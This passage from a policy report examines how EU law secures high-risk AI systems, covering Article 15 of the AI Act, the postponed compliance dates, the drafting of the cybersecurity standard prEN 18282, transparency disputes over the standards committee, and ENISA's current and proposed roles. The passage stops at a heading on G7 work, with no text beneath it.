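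Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component. This reading is mostly compatible with the first principle, though it sounds like the opposite. A provider can test the model separately, find that invisible text often fools it, and then show that the complete system catches the problem. The two readings would conflict only if each component had to pass on its own. The Act's wording favours the Joint Research Centre on that point, because it requires "high-risk AI systems" to be resilient. Providers still need component tests to know what the rest of the system has to compensate for.

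### When the Cyber Resilience Act also applies

Some products fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. For example, a CV sorter that employers install on their own computers is both a high-risk AI system and a software product. Medical devices do not fall under both, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare providers from proving the same thing twice. According to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance firm, a product is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, the document in which it takes responsibility for compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection that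 Article 15 requires.

Under the third condition of Article 12, a manufacturer that has dealt with stolen passwords and buffer overflows but ignored data poisoning has not demonstrated the level of protection in Article 15. Recital 77 of the AI Act supports this reading, since it states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Article 12 therefore mainly saves the manufacturer a second set of paperwork. The manufacturer still has to show accuracy and robustness against accidents separately under the AI Act.

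### The new dates

The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, postponed them. The Commission had proposed linking their start date to the readiness of standards and other support, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators chose fixed dates instead.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
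|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the rules under the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

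The amendment also put the rule from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act, without changing its effect. The law firm Hannes Snellman lists Article 12 as applying from 11 December 2027, so a provider of recruitment software will have to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act for nine days before Article 12 applies.

Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt from Article 15 unless their design changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a CV sorter before that date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption could discourage security improvements, because a provider that redesigns an old system to resist attacks might have to bring the whole product into line with the Act. The scope of the exemption will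 depend heavily on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

### Did the delay only buy time?

Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development. The European Parliament and Council also blamed the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of other guidance.

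Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". In Raposo's view, the underlying problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not change that.

Supporters of the delay reply that companies needed the time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement was partly meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements start. The European Parliament and Council also call on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays.

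Raposo is right that little of substance has changed on security. The wording of Article 15 is the same, and "appropriate" is no clearer. A delay can still be worthwhile if someone uses it to write the missing detail, because small firms would otherwise have to work out their own thresholds. However, the call on the Commission appears in a recital, which creates no binding duty, and the new dates no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. If prEN 18282 is still a draft on 2 December 2027, the provider of a new CV sorter will still have to comply with Article 15 and show by its own means that its defences are appropriate.

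## How are the standards written, and who takes part?

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, may be ready before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment and other stand-alone uses. iTeh's website gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027, almost eleven months before then. But publication alone does not give providers a presumption of conformity, and the date depends on the remaining steps going smoothly.

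### From the Commission's request to a draft

Regulation 1025/2012 sets out how the Commission and the standards bodies work together (European Union, 2012). The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request. It sent the first one on AI in May 2023. The AI Act did not exist yet, so the Commission based that request on the proposal for the Act, as the text of the current request confirms. The current request, C(2025) 3871, replaced the first and follows the final law. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have involved small firms and societal groups.

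The committee then opens a work item, a formal decision to write a particular document. The German standards body's project record for *prEN 18282* gives the start date as 2 October 2024. That was more than sixteen months after the first request and about seven months before the original deadline, so the draft was likely to be late.

Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text in a working group. European Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote. In a February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission counted seven such officials in JTC 21. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems, but do not write the text. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The other two, one of them from the cybersecurity policy unit, are less active.

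In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce for JTC 21, the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft again in late 2025 and listed the improvements it would need to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafting team then rewrote it comprehensively, aiming to finish before Christmas.

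The officials work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN-CENELEC. It says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. A requirement such as "The provider shall employ experienced security staff" would fail the last criterion. These criteria are hard to meet for a standard that has to define precisely what "appropriate" means in Article 15.

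### The public enquiry and what follows it

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies circulate the draft, collect comments and vote. Anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national body. The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026. The comment period ended on 6 July in Serbia, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282* (2026), and on 15 July in Germany, according to the German standards body, DIN (2026). Each country allowed about 60 days. The enquiry on the quality management standard, prEN 18286, was longer, at 12 weeks, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

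The working group normally goes through the comments next and decides which to accept. Members then hold a formal vote on the final text, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If they approve it, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

The Commission then assesses the standard. For the AI Act, it is using its own staff, with help from the Joint Research Centre, instead of the outside consultants it often relies on. It has also promised to check each draft before the enquiry, to avoid finding a fatal problem at the end. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

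The listings of prEN 18282 do not give the result of the summer's vote. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the quality management standard as published and prEN 18282 as still in development. The quality management standard was published in October 2026, about nine months after its enquiry ended. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would come out around April 2027, three months later than forecast.

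| European step | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Commission request | May 2023; new request in 2025 | None |
| Work item | 2 October 2024 | New work item proposal |
| Working-group draft | Major rewrite in late 2025 | Working draft, then committee draft |
| Public enquiry | May to July 2026 | Draft International Standard |
| Formal vote | Not needed if the enquiry vote was positive | Final Draft International Standard |
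| Publication | Forecast for 12 January 2027 | International Standard |
| Commission assessment and citation | Still to come | None |

### How an international standard becomes a European one

The ISO/IEC procedure is similar up to publication. It mainly adds a committee draft, on which national members comment before the public enquiry. Each member has one vote, whatever the size of the country, and may decide whether to adopt the finished standard.

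Two agreements reduce duplicate work between the European and international bodies. ISO and CEN signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991, and IEC and CENELEC signed the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. Under both, one side can lead the drafting while the two sides vote on the same text in parallel. If both approve it, the text becomes both an international and a European standard. The Frankfurt Agreement gives international work more priority, since CENELEC normally offers new projects to IEC first. The European bodies can also adopt existing international standards.

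JTC 21 uses both routes. ISO/IEC is leading work on ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard that specifies how AI systems should record events. In November 2025, CEN and CENELEC also opened an enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI within an organisation.

A standard can be adopted as European and still be unsuitable for the AI Act. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two texts define risk differently. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO's definition, a company could consider a CV sorter low-risk because it sells well and rarely fails, even if it regularly harms a small group of applicants.

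JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard and has done the same for cybersecurity. The chapters of prEN 18282 on protective measures follow the list of attacks in Article 15 almost item by item, which an international committee would have had little reason to do. But a firm that sells in Europe and elsewhere may have to follow two standards on the same subject.

*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes applying this caution to all international standards. The European bodies would review each one before adopting it and write a European version if necessary. That would catch mismatches like the one over risk, but would add work to a system already behind schedule.

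### How JTC 21 divides the work

JTC 21 dates from June 2021 and has five working groups:

- **Working Group 1** advises on strategy, looks for gaps and overlaps between the drafts, and hosts a task group on inclusiveness.
- **Working Group 2** covers operations, including risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
- **Working Group 3** covers engineering, including datasets, bias, logging and statistical tests of neural networks.
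- **Working Group 4** covers foundations and social questions, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
- **Working Group 5** covers cybersecurity and wrote prEN 18282. Its remit, according to iTeh's *WG 5*, is to explore how to meet the specific cybersecurity needs of AI systems.

The split between the robustness and cybersecurity groups follows Article 15, which separates accidents from attacks. As a result, two sets of experts may write tests for the same model. If the robustness group asks for accuracy on blurred photographs and the cybersecurity group asks for resistance to deliberately altered ones, a provider may improve one result at the expense of the other. JTC 21 has set up a "technical coherence forum" to find such problems, including terms used inconsistently across drafts.

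Working Group 1 is writing a technical report, TR 18347, to show providers how the AI Act standards fit together and which ones they need to read. ETUC describes it as a guide to the standards' expected structure and content, including the main terms and types of requirement. The seller of a CV sorter could use it to see that prEN 18282 covers poisoned training data, while other standards cover biased data and record-keeping. JTC 21 planned the report partly as a stopgap in case the standards were late, but it is still in development.

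### The delays and the shortcut

CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines by the time JTC 21 met in Copenhagen in November 2025. Commission representatives at the meeting blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of technical expertise. Disagreement also contributed to the delays. The group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider decisions about its text.

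The two organisations' Technical Boards, which supervise the committees, had already stepped in. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they decided on 30 September 2025 to postpone new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they took two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a draft to be published without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

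CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends both measures as temporary and necessary to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, and the enquiry is open to everyone. JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it will start preparing immediately after publication.

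The shortcut's weak point is how it handles comments. ISO also lets committees skip the final vote, but only when the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry. Suppose a commenter shows that a provider could pass a test for adversarial examples by choosing an outdated attack. Under the normal procedure, the working group could fix this before publication. Under the shortcut, the loophole could remain until the second version, and if the Commission did not notice it, providers who exploited it would still get a presumption of conformity. A national body that spotted the problem could vote against the draft, but that would delay the rest of it too.

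The shortcut made more sense when the Technical Boards adopted it, before legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The delay leaves more time to resolve the comments first. The case for doing so is particularly good for prEN 18282, because it was rewritten only months before the enquiry and commenters had less time with it than with the quality management standard.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports on a Commission plan from October to cut the average time it takes to set a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, let other organisations contribute, and clarify when it can issue "common specifications", its own substitute for missing standards. The AI work is not slow by these figures. If prEN 18282 comes out in January, it will have taken a little over two years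 from the work item, or under four from the first request. The original deadline allowed less than two years from the request, although there was little agreed practice to write down.

### Who sits on the committee?

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, along with observers from Japan and Canada. Their employers are much harder to identify, because JTC 21's internal membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics on how many come from industry.

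The best available figure on who takes part comes from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. According to the European Commission's summary of the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, says industry dominates the committee and the largest technology companies have too many seats.

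The questionnaire does not settle the matter. Its summary groups "independents" with charities and universities, although an independent consultant may have technology companies as clients. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every drafting session while a volunteer from a charity attends a few. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

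EU law gives four stakeholder organisations a recognised role, and all four follow JTC 21's work. The sums below are the average yearly EU grants they receive for all their standards work, not just AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
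| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

Other groups also take part, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Civil society groups even lead some of the work, but they have to spread modest budgets over many subjects. The Commission acknowledges that it is hard for them to contribute because the process is long and expensive and they lack specialist skills.

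The Commission also defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, it would have to exclude the providers of AI systems. This is a good argument for having engineers from AI companies in Working Group 5, since they know which attacks succeed in practice. The argument is weaker for decisions about how much risk to accept. For example, a provider of CV-sorting systems benefits from a lenient limit on successful attacks, while much of the harm falls on applicants who lose their place to someone who cheated.

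The AI Act makes this problem more serious than it is for most products. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a scholarly article on the Act, points out that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, says it wants each request assessed for compatibility with fundamental rights before the Commission sends it.

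### Closed meetings and paid texts

People outside the process can see little of it. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that cooperate in the work, and JTC 21 does not publish its minutes. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials pointed out that transparency is part of CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, which participants hear at the start of each meeting. Under the same code, participants who use information that is not in the official minutes must not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for.

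Reading the draft can also cost money. DIN sells the English text of prEN 18282 from €149.80, which is trivial for a large provider but may deter a small charity that wants to comment on several drafts. BEUC wants free access to all harmonised standards. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case in March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that this applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, when it is too late for the public to influence that version.

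Corporate Europe Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group asked for experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents to be published. It had earlier requested some of this information from the Commission, where officials replied that they held no documents showing affiliations and did not receive agendas and minutes directly. Several officials do have access to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents, but the platform belongs to the standards bodies.

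Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued in its reply that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It attached a statement in which CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards. Their examples were a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The public cannot learn from any of these who proposed or opposed a particular requirement.

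In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of their work, and that it is trying to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. Two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to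 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The request does not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC, which are private organisations. The standardisation request may be its most practical way to influence them. The current one requires reports on who takes part, and a future one could require CEN and CENELEC to publish experts' affiliations. They could refuse such a request, but the Commission funds part of their work and decides whether their standards have legal effect.

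## What does ENISA do, and what can it not do?

ENISA can comment on a draft such as prEN 18282, but national members vote on it and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. ENISA can therefore influence AI security standards only by persuading the people who write and approve them.

### The mandate under the 2019 Act

The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) sets out ENISA's current mandate. According to ENISA's *EU Certification Cornerstone*, the Act made ENISA a permanent agency and created an EU framework for certifying the security of products and services. Four of the agency's tasks matter most here:

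- It advises the Commission and national governments on cybersecurity policy and law.
- It supports member states. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page explains that ENISA helps countries handle incidents if they ask, and acts as the secretariat for a network of national incident response teams.
- It prepares certification schemes, which the Commission then adopts. Certification is voluntary.
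- It monitors standards. Under Article 8, reproduced in Prighter's *Market, cybersecurity certification, and standardisation*, ENISA follows developments in standardisation and recommends technical specifications for certification schemes where no standard exists.

None of this allows ENISA to adopt a standard. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI do that for Europe.

ENISA does not enforce the AI Act either. Once Article 15 applies, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will enforce it against the providers of most high-risk systems. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models and, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. If the provider of one of the most advanced models fails to deal with serious risks, the Commission can demand access to the model, order the provider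 to withdraw it, or fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

If ENISA's staff found that invisible text could fool a popular CV-screening tool, they could warn employers and alert the national authority, but they could not order the provider to fix it.

### Three reports on securing AI

ENISA's first major report on the subject, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), listed the parts of an AI system that need protection, including data, models, tools and the people involved, and the threats to each. These threats included accidents, such as outages, as well as attacks. The report's main contribution was a shared description of the problem, and it offered less guidance on solutions.

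*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) went further by linking threats to security controls. For each threat, it lists the vulnerabilities that make the threat possible and the controls that address those vulnerabilities. For evasion, one vulnerability is that the system cannot detect abnormal inputs. The controls include screening inputs for adversarial examples and adding such examples to the training data.

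The middle step makes the mapping more useful than a checklist. The firm with the car-damage classifier could start from "evasion", notice that its product does not screen the photographs, and see which controls might help. A firm that had already dealt with that vulnerability could move on to the next one. But the mapping does not show how well a control works, so the car firm could adopt every control on the list and still have a classifier that is easy to fool.

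The two reports did not cover the whole life of an AI system or the infrastructure around it, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*. The Commission therefore asked ENISA to identify existing practices and requirements across the EU. ENISA responded in 2023 with *A Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, which has three layers:

1. The first is ordinary cybersecurity for the computers and networks that an AI system runs on.
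2. The second deals with what is specific to AI, such as data poisoning and evasion, and calls for risk assessment throughout the system's life.
3. The third adds what is specific to a sector, such as health or energy.

A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays would patch its servers under the first layer and check where the training images came from under the second. Under the third, it would consider how a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient and which medical rules apply. The order reflects the framework's main recommendation to treat AI security as an addition to existing security practices. Bezombes and colleagues took a similar view of standards in their study for ENISA that year.

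ENISA also surveyed national authorities about their AI security requirements, monitoring and enforcement. ComplexDiscovery reports that the results showed low readiness. The survey predates the final AI Act, so some authorities may have been waiting for the law. Still, three years later legislators cited the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

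### How the work reaches the standards

ENISA's reports are not binding, but its advice can influence the standards in a few ways. The AI Act makes ENISA a permanent member of the advisory forum, a group of outside stakeholders that the Commission consults when it prepares a request for standards. This gives ENISA a say in the request before anyone starts drafting the standards.

Another way is through individual experts. Scott Cadzow, who co-wrote the 2023 standardisation study, has also chaired ETSI's committee on securing AI. ENISA also deals directly with standards bodies in its certification work, as its *Product Security and Certification* describes.

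It is much harder to tell how much ENISA has changed the text of any standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft assumes that conventional security is in place and adds measures for AI, much like the first two layers of ENISA's framework. But experts could easily have come up with that structure on their own, and JTC 21 does not publish the minutes that might show whether they did.

ENISA has no formal part in the Commission's final check of the AI Act standards either.

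### What the Cybersecurity Act 2 would change

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2019 Act with *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would give ENISA a much larger role in standards. Under Article 18, ENISA would draft technical specifications and guidance to support EU cybersecurity law. It would also take part in standards work, sometimes leading it, and help the Commission assess draft harmonised standards.

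These tasks can conflict, because an agency that helps write a standard will find it hard to judge that standard fairly. Article 18 therefore requires ENISA to act impartially, which includes leaving a technical committee or pausing its work there if that work conflicts with its other tasks.

It is not entirely clear whether ENISA could assess AI standards under this article. The article covers harmonised standards for laws "in the field of cybersecurity" and specifically mentions the Cyber Resilience Act, but not the AI Act. Most of the AI Act is not about cybersecurity, but Article 15(5) is. Including prEN 18282 would make sense, since ENISA has studied the subject for years, but legislators would do better to say so explicitly. The change may still come too late for the first version of that standard.

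Standards bodies worry more about ENISA's technical specifications. CEN and CENELEC (2026) want the specifications to remain a last resort and standards to remain the "backbone" of certification schemes. They have an interest in this because ENISA would be competing with them, but they also have a point. A harmonised standard goes through a public enquiry in every member country, while Article 18 requires none for ENISA's specifications. Article 18 also gives the specifications no presumption of conformity. They could still gain legal weight indirectly, because the Commission could refer to them in a certification scheme, and some certificates would create a presumption of conformity with other EU laws.

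ENISA would also get more money and staff. The Commission estimates a budget of €341 million for 2028 to 2034. That is about €49 million a year, 81.5% more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 budget of roughly €27 million. The proposal would add 118 full-time posts. The increase looks larger than it is because some of the money would pay for work ENISA already does under separate agreements with the Commission, such as maintaining the platform on which manufacturers report vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act.

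The proposal would give ENISA many tasks besides standards. ENISA would issue early alerts about attacks, set up a helpdesk for ransomware victims, and oversee schemes that attest to people's cybersecurity skills. It would normally have 12 months to prepare each certification scheme. Engineers who can judge a test for data poisoning would be useful for several of these tasks, so ENISA could easily have too few of them left for standards work.

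The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the proposal before it becomes law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), member states generally supported the aims in May but wanted the new operational tasks clarified, including the alerts and the helpdesk. Several also questioned the cost of each sending two national experts to ENISA, 54 in total. Tar (2026), in *EU cybersecurity rules compromise expected in early June*, reported that Cyprus would present a compromise text on ENISA before Ireland took over the talks in July. In June, the legislative tracker BILL listed the proposal at first reading in Parliament.

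### The Action Plan of July 2026

The Commission did not wait for the new law before giving ENISA more to do on AI. Its *Action Plan* of 7 July assigns the agency these main tasks, each shared with the Commission or other bodies:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Guidance on protection against AI-powered attacks and on using AI tools securely | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Preparing vulnerability databases and reporting systems for flaws that AI discovers | From the third quarter of 2026 |
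| A blueprint for access to advanced AI models for cybersecurity | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing such models | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| A pilot campaign to help fix important open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The blueprint responds to limits that some AI companies place on access to models that are good at finding security flaws. The companies restrict access because attackers could misuse the models. European governments became concerned about access after Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026). If an electricity company wants to use such a model to search its control software for flaws, its access may depend on unpublished criteria set by a foreign AI company.

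ENISA and the Commission are to propose criteria for different kinds of organisation, security conditions to prevent misuse, and a simpler procedure for granting access. The blueprint should also set out what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government cut off access. But the blueprint is only guidance, so an AI company could still refuse access to an electricity company.

The **testing platform** would let public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure try out models in simulated networks, without risk to real ones. Participants would arrange their own access to the models, pay their own costs and choose their own test methods. ENISA would control who can use the platform and combine the results, in coordination with the Joint Research Centre. If participants' methods differ widely, the combined results may be hard to interpret.

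The platform is not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act. The Commission plans to support a separate centre in 2027 to evaluate models and the risks they pose.

That separation shows that little of the plan is about AI security as the standards use the term. Most of it concerns AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. The plan briefly mentions data poisoning, adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and refers readers to the AI Act for them. ENISA's guidance on using AI tools securely could help a firm protect its own models, but the blueprint and the open-source campaign would do little for the provider of a CV sorter.

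ENISA has continued to publish analysis in the meantime. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026) covered a new report from the agency on 10 November. The blueprint, the platform and the open-source pilot are due by the end of December.

### More money, or more power?

There is good evidence that ENISA has too few resources. An evaluation for 2017 to 2023, summarised in the European Commission's proposal, found that the agency delivered nearly everything it had planned but had a heavy workload and struggled to fill specialist posts. New laws kept adding to its tasks without a full review of its resources. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that ENISA may now struggle to process a surge of vulnerability reports, because AI finds flaws much faster than people did when legislators designed the reporting system.

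The timing makes this worse, because the Action Plan's deadlines fall in 2026 and the larger budget would not start until 2028. The European Economic and Social Committee also wants new tasks to come with specialist staff and a mandatory workforce plan, according to Digital Watch's *EESC backs revised Cybersecurity Act with warnings on ENISA and supply chains*.

More staff would not solve all of ENISA's problems. The first EU certification scheme took nearly five years to adopt, partly because of political disputes, including one over data sovereignty that additional engineers could not have settled.

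The case for giving ENISA enforcement powers is weaker, but it has some merit. With 27 member states, one country's authority might accept a CV sorter that another's considers insecure. ENISA's survey also suggested that many authorities were poorly prepared. A central enforcer could apply one interpretation of "appropriate" security throughout the EU.

But governments guard their responsibility for national security, and in 2024 the Council asked for a focused and clearly defined mandate for ENISA. Industry also prefers a coordinator. In *EU cybersecurity rules* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE calls for the agency to be a "trusted EU coordination hub". In *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), BusinessEurope supports a single place to report incidents but opposes a central EU store of the data. Companies would probably be even less willing to share details of a successful attack with an agency that could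 fine them for it. ENISA would also be in an awkward position if it wrote specifications, assessed standards and then punished firms that failed to follow them.

ENISA can help national authorities reach consistent decisions without taking over their powers, for example by publishing test methods and training their staff. For AI security standards, the most useful part of the proposal is probably ENISA's role in assessing drafts. Before the Commission cites a standard, ENISA's engineers could try to get an insecure system to pass the proposed test, and tell the Commission if they succeed.

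## How does the EU work with partners abroad on AI security?

ENISA has even less freedom to act abroad than within the EU. It can share expertise with foreign agencies, but it cannot speak for the EU or make commitments on its behalf. Most cooperation on AI security therefore runs through the European Commission, the EU's diplomatic service (the European External Action Service, or EEAS) and the member states' cybersecurity agencies. This cooperation mostly concerns threats, incidents and new laws, and only a small part concerns standards.

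### ENISA's rules for working abroad

In its updated *International Strategy*, ENISA (2026) sets out three levels of commitment to foreign partners:

- Under the limited approach, which is the default, ENISA exchanges information when the occasion arises, for example at a conference. It spends nothing on this beyond travel and conference costs.
- Under the assisting approach, it responds to requests, such as helping to run a training exercise. It can use staff and money that it has already assigned to its objectives.
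- Under the outreach approach, it takes the initiative and can seek dedicated funding, for instance to set up a working arrangement with a priority country.

These levels roughly rank ENISA's partners, though the strategy does not rank countries one by one. ENISA can use outreach with countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway, for any of its objectives. It has working arrangements with the US and Ukraine. It supports talks with the UK and NATO only when the Commission and the EEAS, which lead those talks, ask it to. It also supports the Commission in the G7's cybersecurity group. The new priorities are training for EU candidate countries in the Western Balkans, emergency help for associated countries such as Moldova, and a search for other "like-minded" partners. The list of priorities includes neither AI nor standards.

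ENISA's partners abroad must share the EU's values and have a strategic relationship with it, and ENISA must avoid contact that would conflict with EU interests or policy. It must also estimate the resources its outreach will need and check that its plans fit EU policy. Its Management Board must approve any agreement that creates legal or financial obligations.

ENISA also needs to consult the Commission and its own Executive Board before it co-signs a document prepared by a foreign body. For example, if Canada's cybersecurity agency wrote a guide to data poisoning that described one defence as sufficient, and ENISA co-signed it, providers might cite ENISA's signature as evidence that their security was "appropriate" under Article 15 of the AI Act. The consultation gives the Commission a chance to prevent that.

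ENISA is also selective because its budget is limited. It is already short of staff, and requests from outside the EU add to its workload. The think tank interface notes that the number of these requests is growing.

### The arrangements with the US and Ukraine

ENISA signed its arrangement with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in December 2023. ENISA lists three areas of cooperation: training and awareness, which includes inviting the other side to exercises; sharing experience in applying cybersecurity laws, for example on incident reporting; and sharing information about threats. AI and standards are not on the list.

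The two agencies signed at an EU-US Cyber Dialogue, where officials discussed AI. According to Industrial Cyber's *US-EU Cyber Dialogue focuses on protecting critical infrastructure*, officials wanted to encourage the secure use of AI in critical infrastructure. They also discussed standardisation, but for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The arrangement with Ukraine, also from 2023, involves two Ukrainian cybersecurity bodies. Russia's invasion was the main reason for it. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukraine strengthens cooperation with the EU in the field of cybersecurity* describes much the same areas of cooperation: training, good practice and a shared understanding of threats. It does not mention AI standards either.

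NIST would be a more useful American partner on standards than CISA, because NIST writes the US guidance on AI security. But *International Cooperation*, ENISA's overview of its foreign partnerships, lists no arrangement with NIST. Staff at the two agencies may well talk informally at conferences or in standards committees, which ENISA's default approach allows.

### The dialogues with the UK and Japan

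In their post-Brexit trade agreement, the EU and the UK committed to holding cyber dialogues, which are regular meetings between officials (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). ENISA took part in the third dialogue, in Brussels in December 2025.

The UK government (2025) says the agenda included cybercrime, incident response, and how laws can ensure security without overburdening industry. EEAS's *EU-UK* (2025) adds ransomware and crisis coordination. None of these items is specifically about AI standards, although a discussion of compliance burdens could easily lead to them. For example, a British firm that sells CV-sorting software in the UK and the EU would want to know whether one set of security tests would satisfy both.

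The EU and Japan held their seventh dialogue in January 2026. According to EEAS's *Cyber* (2026), they told each other about new rules in areas such as "emerging and critical technologies", which may include AI.

Meetings between the EU and its partners abroad let each side learn about the other's plans early. They are poorly suited to deciding how a provider should test for adversarial examples, because the people who write such tests sit on standards committees.

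### The G7's work on AI security

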